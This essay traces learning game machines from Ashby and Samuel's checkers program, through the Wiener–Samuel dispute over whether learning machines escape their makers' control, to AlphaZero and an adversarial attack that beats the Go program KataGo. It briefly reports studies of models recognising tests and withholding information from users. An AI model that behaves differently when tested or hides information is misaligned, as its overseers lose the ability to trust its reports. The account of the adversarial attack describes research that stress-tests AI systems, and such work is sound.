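1 + 0.55 log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.007 bits

The machine therefore needs nearly 1,400 games before a promising rule is as likely as not to be a better one. (In practice most random rules would be dreadful, and the machine could drop them after a few games.)

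Suppose a coin toss replaces every result. The machine still has its 3,000 rules and as much noise as before, but it will keep rules at random and never improve. If it has the true results and works through a fixed list of equally varied rules, it can improve just as well without any noise. Bigelow and Wiesner were right that noise adds no information, but Ashby's machine can still improve because it gets its information from the results.

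The objection about analysis and strategy is harder to dismiss. In Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, a player can use a simple binary sum to work out whether a position is won or lost, so a machine that uses the sum needs to look only one move ahead. In chess, a machine that could follow every line to the end would need no judgement. Between these extremes, judgement and calculation can substitute for each other. When White has just taken a queen with a queen, a player can look one move further and see Black take back, or can use a formula that allows for the threat. Someone who sees only the chosen move cannot tell which method the player used.

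Ashby's question still makes sense, because an experimenter can fix the depth of search and change only the formula. But the formula that works best at one depth may not work best at another, so his machine would not necessarily develop better judgement in general.

### Intelligence as selection

In 1956 Ashby extended the idea beyond chess. His essay "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", which *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* reprints, treats solving a problem as selecting an answer from the possibilities, and argues that the possibilities are easy to produce. A doodling child might write cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50, 73 binary digits are enough to specify it. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, turning left or right as they collide, encode the equation more than 100,000 times a second. They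 encode false equations of the same length just as often. A child who learns mathematics becomes, in Ashby's words, "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing the false equations.

Ashby thought that people could amplify selection as they amplify power. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a factory running, because his small effort releases a much larger supply of energy. Similarly, a man who decides which of two plumbers to telephone makes a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds the number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby imagined a machine that would do the secretary's part for a whole society. People would ask for fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, and the machine would search for a form of organisation that stayed within those limits.

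The plumber example proves less than Ashby needed. The secretary can make a 15.6-bit selection because somebody has already compiled and alphabetized the directory. A machine looking for a new economy has no such directory, so it must get its information by testing possibilities, as the chess machine does by playing games.

Ashby devoted the second half of the essay to how long such testing would take. If a solution has 1,000 parts, each with 100 possible values, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no machine could try them all. If the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. He expected real social problems to fall in between. He also pointed out that a search is much quicker where small changes have small effects, because the searcher can then move steadily towards the best value. Chess often lacks this continuity,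 since moving a rook one square can transform a position. He therefore thought chess a misleading test of a mechanical brain.

Ashby's chess calculation contains a mistake. He gave each side ten pieces with about six moves apiece, and put the number of ways to play two moves each at 6⁴⁰. A machine checking a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years. But this figure assumes that all ten pieces move at every turn, when only one does. A player therefore has about 60 choices each turn, and the total is 60⁴, or about 13 million, which the machine could check in 13 seconds. The brute calculation that Ashby had excluded in 1952 had much better prospects than he realised.

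The commentary *the legend of john henry's cerebellum* credits Ashby with seeing that people can build a machine to solve problems they cannot solve themselves, as long as they can recognise a solution. It adds that the AI industry is now rediscovering this very quickly. In chess, a solution is unusually easy to recognise because the rules define checkmate exactly.

### Programs that play themselves

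For decades the strongest chess programs used the approach that Ashby had set aside. Ensmenger's history *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) argues that deep minimax search came to dominate the field and taught researchers little about intelligence in general. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by combining very fast search with an evaluation function handcrafted by experts. It could beat its programmers, but its evaluation of positions relied largely on human judgement, so it did not answer Ashby's question.

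Samuel's checkers program had already adjusted its own evaluation in the 1950s, but the clearest test in chess came in 2017. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that began with the rules of chess and no other knowledge of the game. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result. A search uses these to decide which lines to explore. The program plays both sides of a game, then adjusts the network's numbers to reduce

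(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

Here *z* is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and π is the share of the search that went to each move. The sum runs over all the moves, and a further small term stops the network's numbers from growing too large. The first part of the formula uses game results to correct the program's judgement, and the second trains the network to estimate immediately what the search found.

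Noise plays roughly the role Ashby gave it. The numbers in AlphaZero's network start at random, and the program adds noise to the move probabilities so that it keeps exploring. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program for the board game Go, also used a rule like his for keeping and discarding. A new network replaced the best one so far only if it won 55 per cent of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this contest and continually adjusted a single network instead.

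*Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts AlphaZero's training at about 20 million games to reach superhuman strength and 44 million to beat Stockfish, a champion program whose rules for judging positions were largely written by hand. Silver and colleagues report that in a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which may have handicapped it, but it still examined 70 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero must therefore have won by judging positions better, and its designers had not supplied that judgement.

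Ashby was right on the main question, though his critics were right about some of the details. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess came from millions of games, not from the noise. Its judgement came partly from analysis, since the network learns to imitate its own search, and this supports the view that analysis and strategy are hard to separate. The information also did not come from an environment in the ordinary sense, because the program played only against itself and every result followed from rules its designers had supplied. Those rules logically implied everything the program needed, but the designers had not worked out the consequences.

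AlphaZero also improves far more efficiently than it would by drawing new rules at random after each failure. The network's output varies smoothly with its adjustable numbers, so training can calculate which way to change them, even though the value of a chess position doesn't vary smoothly as the pieces move. Ashby was right that continuity speeds up a search, though he had looked for it on the board and AlphaZero's designers found it in the network.

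Self-play also addresses Wiener's fear that badly chosen opponents could ruin a learning chess machine, as the wrong riders ruin a horse. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Wiener also advised designers to separate what a machine may learn from what it may not change. He warned that if learning can change the rules of chess, the machine may turn without notice into one that does a quite different task. AlphaZero's designers kept both the rules and the value of winning fixed.

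In 2026 chess programs are far stronger than any human player, and they still combine an evaluation function with a search, as *Learning to Play* points out in describing Turing's program. Stockfish now uses a neural network for its evaluation too. Some small experiments are closer to Ashby's original proposal. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) began with a chess engine that had won none of its 30 games against a program of amateur strength. The experiment used simulated evolution to produce networks that re-ranked the engine's five top-rated moves, and with them the engine won between 43 and 52 per cent of the time. The networks learned only when to overrule the engine, not how to play chess from scratch.

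A computer can check a formal proof as reliably as it can recognise checkmate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It took up 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. But nobody had to judge all 17 million lines by eye to know that the proof was correct.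 Ashby's machine for reorganising society would have no comparable test, only his three conditions about jobs, crime and income, and a society could meet all three and still be a miserable place to live.

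## Samuel's checkers program and his dispute with Wiener

Ashby argued that a machine could come to play better than its designer, and Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that did. He worked on it in his spare time for some years, and chose checkers (draughts in Britain) because its rules are simpler than those of chess. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program looked ahead, memorised positions and adjusted its own evaluation function by playing against itself. Wiener took the program as proof that machines can escape the full control of the people who make them. Samuel disagreed in print in 1960 and still disagreed in 1981.

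### How the program chose a move

A complete analysis of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, so Samuel's program, which ran on an IBM 704 computer, followed Shannon's scheme. It looked some moves ahead, scored the positions it reached and chose by minimax, usually in about 30 seconds. Samuel normally set a minimum of three moves, counting each side's moves separately, but the program looked further if a capture had just happened or was about to. Beyond five moves it continued only while there was a capture to make, and at 20 it stopped because it had run out of memory. Shannon had warned against scoring positions in the middle of an exchange, and these rules meant that the program seldom did so.

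The score was a sum of terms, each multiplied by a weight. The most important term compared the two sides' pieces, with a king worth three points and an ordinary man two. Samuel fixed the sign of this term himself. If he had reversed it, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing. He in effect called the sign one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

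### Learning by heart

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In rote learning, the program saved each position it met in play, along with the score its look-ahead had produced. Suppose the program looks three moves ahead and the position it reaches there is already in its memory. The saved score took account of three further moves, so the program is in effect looking six moves ahead. It saves the new score too, and can use it in a later game to look nine moves ahead.

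At first the program had trouble finishing games it had already won. Two kings nearly always beat one, so once it had stored enough of these positions, every available move led to a win and it couldn't tell a direct route from a pointless one. Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score slightly for each move of look-ahead. If a win counts 100 and each move subtracts 1, a win in five moves scores 95 and a win in nine scores 91, so the program takes the quicker one. When it is losing, the same rule makes it choose the slower defeat. Several early attempts at machine learning had failed because they lacked this, which Samuel called a "sense of direction".

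Samuel also had the program delete stored positions that grew too old. Each position's age rose by one at regular intervals and halved whenever the program used the position. With about 53,000 positions in memory, the program played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game much better. He rated this version as a rather better-than-average novice.

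### Changing the weights

The other method changed the weights in the evaluation function. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener illustrated the idea with command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. He wrote that their relative importance might be 10:3:2 or 9:4:4. To see the difference this makes, suppose move A scores 5 for command, 1 for mobility and 1 for pieces, while move B scores 4, 3 and 2.

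| Weights | Move A | Move B | The machine plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:3:2 | 50 + 3 + 2 = 55 | 40 + 9 + 4 = 53 | A |
| 9:4:4 | 45 + 4 + 4 = 53 | 36 + 12 + 8 = 56 | B |

Move A is one point better on command, but two points worse on mobility and one worse on pieces. The machine chooses it only if the weight for command is greater than the weight for pieces plus twice the weight for mobility. With three weights and two moves, anyone can work this out. Samuel's program had 16 adjustable terms and applied them to every position at the end of its look-ahead, so even a person who knew all the weights would have had great difficulty predicting its move.

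Samuel's program adjusted its weights during games, whereas Wiener's learning machine did so between them. Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won or was ahead when play stopped, Beta received Alpha's weights for the next game. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a drastic change meant to get Alpha improving again when small adjustments no longer helped.

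Suppose that Alpha scores a position at +4. It makes its move, its opponent replies, and Alpha looks ahead again and gets +10. The difference of +6 suggests that the earlier score was too low, and that the terms which had counted in Alpha's favour deserved more weight. For each term, the program kept a running average of how often the term's sign agreed with the sign of this difference:

new average = old average + (±1 − old average) / *N*

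The program used +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. If the old average is 0.5 and *N* is 32, agreement raises it to about 0.52 and disagreement lowers it to about 0.45. *N* grew with the number of moves but never passed 256, so that recent experience could outweigh old experience. The program then turned the averages into weights that differed by powers of two. If the highest average was between two and three times another term's average, the term with the highest average got four times the other's weight. If it was between three and four times as large, that term got eight times the other's weight.

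Alpha was in effect training its quick estimate of a position to match the better estimate it reached a move later, an early form of temporal-difference learning. A program trained only to make its own scores agree might settle on scores that are consistent but useless. Samuel's program was partly protected from this because learning could not change the piece term, which kept the scores tied to something that matters in checkers.

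Samuel supplied 38 terms besides the piece term, and the program used 16 of them at a time. After each move, it recorded a mark against the term with the lowest average. When a term had eight marks, it went to the back of a queue of the 22 unused terms, and the term at the front replaced it. There are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 terms from 38, even before setting weights, so Samuel could not have compared them all himself.

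Samuel also found that the program's weights swung back and forth, a fault Wiener would have recognised. This happened because the program at first compared each new score with an earlier one calculated before its latest change of weights. Samuel likened the problem to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. He fixed it by having the program recalculate the earlier score with the corrected weights.

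### Ten hours of play

Samuel reported that 8 or 10 hours of playing time was enough for the program to learn to play better than the person who wrote it. At 30 seconds a move, 10 hours allows only about 1,200 moves, whereas AlphaZero later played tens of millions of games. Wiener gave the time as 10 to 20 hours in 1960 and as "a day or so" in *God and Golem, Inc.*, but the difference does not affect their dispute.

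In an early test of 28 games, the program started with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all equally weighted, and went on to discard and replace 29 different terms. At least 20 terms had the largest weight at some point. Two of them later regained it with their signs reversed, so features that had counted in the program's favour now counted against it. After more training, the program played a good middle game but remained weak in the opening and the ending, the opposite of the version that learned by rote. Good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable".

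Beating Samuel was not a high standard, since by his own account he was no expert. His second report, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), described better ways of learning from published games and of looking further ahead. The program had improved greatly, but it still could not outplay masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work gave many people the false impression that checkers was a solved game, which led researchers to neglect it for more than 25 years.

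Wiener overrated the program too. He wrote that checkers programs were already "recognized to be better than those of a checker master" in their play up to the end game, which Samuel's own verdict in 1967 contradicts. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed to this remark in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) while defending Wiener. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had cited Wiener as an example of boasting about AI, because Wiener had written that chess machines could find the textbook replies to a master's moves until some point in the middle game. Under the ironic heading "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates", Papert rightly defended the chess claim by pointing out that Dreyfus had left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that such machines go very wrong when they do go wrong.

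### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener presented his argument in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. The association's journal, *Science*, published a version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) attacked a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People often took this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could step in and change its policy at any time. Wiener thought the belief led them to dismiss real dangers.

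Wiener argued that machines can overcome "some of the limitations of their designers", which can make them both effective and dangerous. He accepted that people could probably understand the elements of any machine's behaviour eventually, but they might do so only after the machine had finished its task, because it works so much faster than they do.

Wiener's main example was checkers. He distinguished several levels of policy in a game. A player chooses moves by some standard, may revise that standard based on past games, and may also decide how far back to look, since old games can become irrelevant. Wiener compared these levels to Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of logical types, which runs from classes to classes of classes and so on. A machine with fixed weights has only the lowest level. Samuel's program reached the next level by revising its weights, but Samuel himself decided how much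 of the past should count when he limited *N* to 256. Wiener saw no definite limit to how many levels machines might reach, though he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

Wiener concluded that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He also credited them with originality in their tactics and in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

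Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960 under Wiener's title, with the words "A Refutation" added. In its central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no magic powers or will of its own, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer has specified. Anyone who believes otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

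Samuel's employer, IBM, sold computers, so it had an interest in reassuring the public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline about IBM experts seeing no threat of electronic brains taking over the world. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". But he held much the same opinion in 1981, writing from Stanford University, so there is little reason to think he was only speaking for IBM.

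### What Samuel had put in

"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean that everything a program does follows from its instructions and the input it receives. This is true of the checkers program, but a programmer may still not know what will come out. Someone who programs a computer to list the prime numbers has in this sense put in the millionth one, 15,485,863, without knowing what it is.

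The phrase can also mean that a machine produces no useful idea that its programmer did not already have. Samuel's own results count against this claim. He reported that the correct signs and weights were "unknown and unspecified" when learning began. He also declined to improve the program by giving it standard openings or other human knowledge of technique. The good weights came from the games, as good rules would have in Ashby's imaginary chess machine.

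Samuel had a better case about the terms, because the program could select and reweight those on his list but could not add a new one. He wanted it to generate its own, but wrote that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to do this. He had tried and failed to define some of the concepts that experts used, so the program lacked them. He had found other terms more or less by accident, including one that measures how far the pieces are spread from a diagonal of the board.

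Wiener acknowledged that the machine's set of factors might be rigid. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he added that a human player's choice of policies is also limited, by intelligence and imagination, and that these limits are not essentially different from the machine's. On originality, Wiener was right about the weights, but his comparison of the limits seems hasty, because a human player can learn a new concept from a book or an opponent, and Samuel's program could not.

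### Foresight and control

Wiener argued that a designer who had foreseen a machine's new habits could easily beat it. This argument works for a machine that makes mistakes, as Samuel's did, because anyone who knew all its replies in advance could look for a line of play that beats it. Samuel's losses to his program are therefore good evidence that he had not foreseen what it would do. The argument doesn't hold for every machine, since the designer of a perfect noughts-and-crosses player can foresee each of its moves and still never win.

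Samuel's reply in *Science* did not really deny this. The "subsidiary intentions" that a machine derives by following rules can surprise the person who wrote the rules, just as the theorems of geometry can surprise someone who accepts its axioms. His own experiments had surprised him too, for instance when the weights began to oscillate.

Wiener admitted in *God and Golem, Inc.* that Samuel beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice, but he insisted that the machine had learned to win. Samuel's comeback shows that people who keep learning can overtake a machine whose improvement has levelled off, as it did in the version that adjusted its weights. Samuel could win without being able to predict the program's moves, much as one chess player beats another.

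But being outplayed by a machine is very different from losing control of it. While the program was beating him, Samuel could still stop it, change any of its settings or return it to an earlier state, so he had nearly complete control in the present-day sense. Wiener's claim holds because of the word "completely", which also makes it a modest claim. Samuel mentions intervening "if it becomes apparent" that the learning is not working properly, but he did not know in advance what he might need to correct. In checkers he could safely wait to find out, since a bad move could at worst lose a game.

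### A reversed sign needs no will

Much of Samuel's reply attacked the idea that machines have a will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on that idea. In the early 1950s Wiener had denied that the danger lay in "an independent will and purpose", and his case in 1960 was mainly about machines whose actions people cannot foresee or correct in time. He came closest to suggesting that machines have a will when he compared the problem to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. But a slave has interests of his own, and Samuel could fairly have asked where a machine would get any.

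Samuel's choice between magic and a mechanical human will is also less decisive than he supposed. Many philosophers accept that human actions have mechanical causes but deny that this makes the will an illusion. For them, showing that a program follows rules would not settle whether it could have a will, though it is safe to say that the checkers program had none.

The program could still have done the wrong thing. In Samuel's own example, if the sign of the piece term had been reversed, the program would have played to lose, and more training would have made it better at losing. Without any malfunction, each of its subsidiary intentions would have followed correctly from its instructions, but the result would have been the opposite of what Samuel wanted. So even if Samuel was right that all of a machine's intentions derive from its programmer, the machine could still be dangerous.

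Samuel might have answered that a reversed sign is the programmer's mistake. That is a good reason to hold the programmer responsible and a useful reply to anyone who blames "the computer" for a decision people made, but it is less comforting to those harmed by the mistake.

### Samuel in 1981

Wiener died in 1964. In 1981 the mathematician Pesi Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked Samuel to comment on some of his papers about automation. In a draft dated 3 March, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised Wiener's early-1950s paper of the same name as level-headed, but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel called it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had contributed so much to progress.

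Samuel also thought Wiener had misjudged what computers would be good at. Wiener had expected automatic factories fairly soon and doubted that machines could take over the work of clerks and librarians. By 1981 computers were mainly processing information, while factories still lacked machines that could see well enough to do even menial jobs. Wiener had been calm in the early 1950s partly because he believed computers would remain far less complex than brains. Samuel acknowledged that this gap had narrowed greatly.

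Samuel sent Masani the revised comments the next day. In the covering letter, Samuel (1981) admitted that he had found it very difficult "to differ with Professor Wiener as much as I do" and still write a satisfactory review. The same file contains some alternative paragraphs. In one, he wrote that recent developments would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession, which does not fit well with the claim that events had shown Wiener's fears to be unjustified. In another, he accused Wiener's followers of doing science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

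"Largely unjustified" is a fair enough judgement on the years up to 1981, since no learning machine had caused the kind of disaster Wiener feared. But Wiener had tied the danger to machines becoming more capable, and had not said when it would come. Few of the computers that Samuel praised for processing information learned anything, so their good record was weak evidence about learning machines.

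### Trained systems in 2025 and 2026

Samuel's best argument, which concerned his list of terms, no longer applies. A modern neural network forms its own internal features during training. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess without being given a list of what matters in a position. The developers of a large language model write the training procedure and choose the data, but nobody writes the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In the weak sense, all of such a model's output still comes from what went in, including the user's request. But much of what went in was text by millions of people who were not programming anything, and no developer has read it all.

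This makes it hard to describe a model's apparent intentions as those of its programmer, "as specified in advance". Needham and colleagues had to experiment on finished models to learn whether the models could tell tests from real use, because no specification contained the answer. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI likewise needed experiments to find out how often models withheld relevant information from users. Samuel was right that none of this involves magic, but asking a model's builders is not enough to learn how it will behave, because they have to test it too.

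## Whether a machine needs a human-like mind to win

Samuel's checkers program beat him, although it had no will and no ideas about checkers beyond the terms on his list. Wiener thought winning often depends less on the quality of a mind than people suppose. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, he looked for the reason in fights between animals.

### The mongoose and the cobra

A cobra's bite can kill a mongoose, yet the mongoose almost always kills the cobra and comes away unhurt. Wiener took the puzzle from Rudyard Kipling's story "Rikki-Tikki-Tavi" and based his answer on a fight he had watched and films of others. He saw no reason to think the mongoose moved faster or more accurately than the snake.

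In his account, the mongoose starts with a feint, which provokes the cobra to strike, then dodges and feints again. The animals fall into a rhythm, but the mongoose's feints come earlier and earlier relative to the strikes. Suppose the cobra strikes every two seconds and stays stretched out for half a second. A feint 0.2 seconds before a strike only provokes it. If later feints come 0.6, 1.0 and finally 1.6 seconds before the next strike, the last falls 0.4 seconds after the previous strike, when the snake is still extended and can't move quickly. At that point the mongoose stops feinting and bites through the cobra's brain.

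Wiener wrote that the cobra's actions are "single darts, each one for itself", whereas the mongoose's actions depend on much of the fight so far. To that extent, he wrote, the mongoose acts like a learning machine. He found the same pattern when a road runner attacks a rattlesnake and when a bullfighter draws the bull into a rush that leaves it exposed. In championship tennis, too, a player has to force a series of returns that leave the opponent in a worse and worse position, because hitting each ball perfectly is not enough.

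This is thin evidence, and Wiener did not guarantee his interpretation. He acknowledged that the mongoose's stiff coat gives it some protection. Biochemists have since found that the mongoose also has some resistance to cobra venom, so it can survive more mistakes than he thought. Wiener credited the mongoose with a much more highly organised nervous system than the snake's, so he was not arguing that brains are unimportant. The example supports the narrower point that the mongoose has to predict one kind of opponent better than that opponent predicts it, and can do this without thinking like a person.

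### An opponent known only by its moves

People find it hard to judge a machine's play fairly while they are looking at a machine. Wiener therefore used the example of chess by post, in which the players exchange only moves. In *Cybernetics* he asked the reader to imagine playing such a game without knowing that the opponent was a machine, and so without the prejudices this knowledge might cause. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he added that the reader should also put aside the physical image of a human player.

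This applies to chess the method Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used to define purpose in 1943, which was to judge a thing by its behaviour. It lets someone say that a machine plays carelessly or learns from defeat without first settling whether it has a mind. But it leaves a lot out. Two players who make the same moves will seem to have the same chess personality, even if one worked the moves out and the other copied them from a book.

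In his 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener distinguished performance from intelligence. Machines that do not surpass human intelligence, he wrote, "very well may, and often do, transcend man in the performance of tasks". He attributed this to speed and precision, neither of which requires a machine to resemble a person. A pocket calculator, for example, outperforms people at arithmetic. Contests are harder cases, because a machine that is fast and precise at the wrong thing may lose to an opponent who notices the mistake.

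### Nelson did not play the perfect game

In the mathematical theory of games, a player prepares for the best replies an opponent could make. Wiener thought this a poor description of real contests. In his day nobody, including the opponent, could calculate the best replies in chess or checkers, let alone in war. He saw no reason to think that a policy designed for a perfect opponent is also the best one against an opponent as limited as the player.

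Wiener's main example was Horatio Nelson, the British admiral who fought the fleets of continental Europe during the Napoleonic wars. Nelson's crews had been at sea for years, and he knew that the enemy crews were less experienced. Wiener argued that if Nelson had assumed the enemy was as good as he was, he would have had to fight a long, indecisive and possibly losing campaign. Napoleon also relied on the rigidity of Wurmser, the Austrian general who opposed him in Italy. Each commander based his plan on his opponent's record in earlier battles.

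The choice can be put in numbers. Suppose an admiral can fight cautiously or boldly, with these invented chances of a decisive victory:

| Plan | Against an experienced enemy | Against an inexperienced enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 60% |
| Bold | 30% | 90% |

An admiral following minimax chooses the cautious plan, because it wins at least 50 per cent of the time, while the bold plan may win only 30. An admiral who has studied the enemy can do better. If *p* is the probability that the enemy is inexperienced, the bold plan wins 30 + 60*p* per cent of the time and the cautious plan 50 + 10*p*. The bold plan is better when *p* is above 0.4. At 0.8 it wins 78 per cent of the time, against 58 for the cautious plan.

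A defender of game theory could reply that minimax is meant to provide a guarantee that holds whatever the enemy does, not to describe how admirals behave. An admiral who chooses the bold plan is betting that the enemy will fight as it has before, and his chance of success drops to 30 per cent if the enemy has trained hard since the last battle. Wiener was right that great commanders take such bets, but his examples are commanders whose bets succeeded.

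### Levels of policy

A player who relies on an opponent's record also has to decide how to use it. In Wiener's levels of policy, the player first chooses moves, then revises the policy based on past games, and then decides how much of the past still counts. An astute chess player may return to an older style because everyone else has prepared for the fashionable one. Each level requires studying a longer past than the one below.

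Wiener recognised the two lower levels in his own anti-aircraft predictor as well as in Samuel's program. The predictor applied its weights to the last few seconds of a flight, but the weights came from a much longer record.

Wiener thought it futile to look for a policy that would be best at every level. He compared the search to Bertrand Russell's puzzle about a barber who shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves, which leads to a contradiction whether or not the barber shaves himself. The comparison is loose, because a player who keeps asking how to decide how to decide never makes a move but does not contradict himself. To move, he has to stop at some level and treat it as fixed, and an opponent who works one level higher may be able to exploit that.

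This was where Wiener expected people to keep their advantage. He described the brain as a self-organising system that depends on its capacity to turn itself into a new machine, not on perfect accuracy and speed. He would not say at exactly which level the brain was superior, and he expected the level to "shift upwards and upwards" as machines improved. That makes his claim hard to refute, because whenever a machine succeeds at one level, a defender can say the brain is still superior at a higher one. Go programs have since tested the claim better than he could have at the time.

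### How Wiener's estimate of machines changed

Wiener's opinion of chess machines fell as people began to build them, while his opinion of learning machines rose.

| Period | Chess machines | Learning machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | A design on paper might play as well as most people | Not part of the design |
| 1950–54 | Shannon's design might reach master level | Too early for chess, but probably not for long |
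| 1960–61 | Existing machines play fair amateur chess | Checkers machines beat the people who program them |
| 1964 | Existing machines are "comparatively poor things" | The checkers program might soon approach master level |

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener expected a machine on Shannon's plan to play "much safer" chess than any human. By 1964 he thought existing machines seldom played even as well as a competent amateur. He attributed this to the variety of chess, in both its pieces and its stages. Checkers pieces are nearly all alike, and much the same considerations apply for most of the game. In chess, the opening is largely about freeing pieces that can hardly move at first, and the ending needs yet another policy. He concluded that a machine would have to learn each stage separately before it could play like a master.

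Chess-playing friends told Wiener that machines would reach master level within 10 to 25 years. In 1960 he declined to make a prediction himself because he was no expert, but in 1964 he repeated theirs with fewer reservations. The forecast was good, as a machine called Belle reached master strength in 1983 and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. His friends also expected people to lose interest in chess by then, but they have not. Wiener was wrong that the designer had to treat the stages of a game separately, because AlphaZero learned the whole game with a single network, which had to learn for itself how openings and endings differ.

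Wiener named Go among the games that would continue to challenge engineers, noting that it has seven or more recognised levels of mastery. Fifty-two years later, in 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and try to control more of the board. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

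KataGo, a free program first published in 2019, learned Go mainly by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did. With enough search it is far stronger than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out to find a program that could beat it without being good at Go. Their method was as follows:

1. Start a new network with random settings, so that it doesn't inherit KataGo's habits.
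2. Have it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, and train it only on its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When it looks ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Begin with early, weak versions of KataGo and move to stronger ones as it starts to win.

The third step mechanizes Nelson's method. An ordinary self-taught program assumes that its opponent will choose moves the way it does. The attacking program instead uses a model of its particular opponent.

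The first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

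They repeated the training against this patched version and got a more interesting attacker. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Until late in the game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99 per cent. Often it collapses only one move before the capture. These are the results against the unpatched program, with search measured in visits, the number of steps KataGo takes through the game tree before each move:

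| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but it still loses most games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. (With only 50 games, the true figure in the last row could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent.) The attacker used just 600 visits, and giving it more did not help, so it was not winning by looking further ahead. The same attacker loses to human amateurs.

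KataGo resembles the cobra in that nothing that happens in one game changes its policy in the next, though it plans much further ahead than a snake does. The attacker, like the mongoose, could draw on a long record of its opponent's behaviour, but it gathered that record in training, while the mongoose gathers its own during the fight.

Although a program found the attack, a person can learn to use it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the program's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The program's own wins were arguably unfair, because it could practise against a copy of its opponent, as Nelson could not, and its training took 2,223 days of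 processor time, about 14 per cent of what KataGo's had taken.

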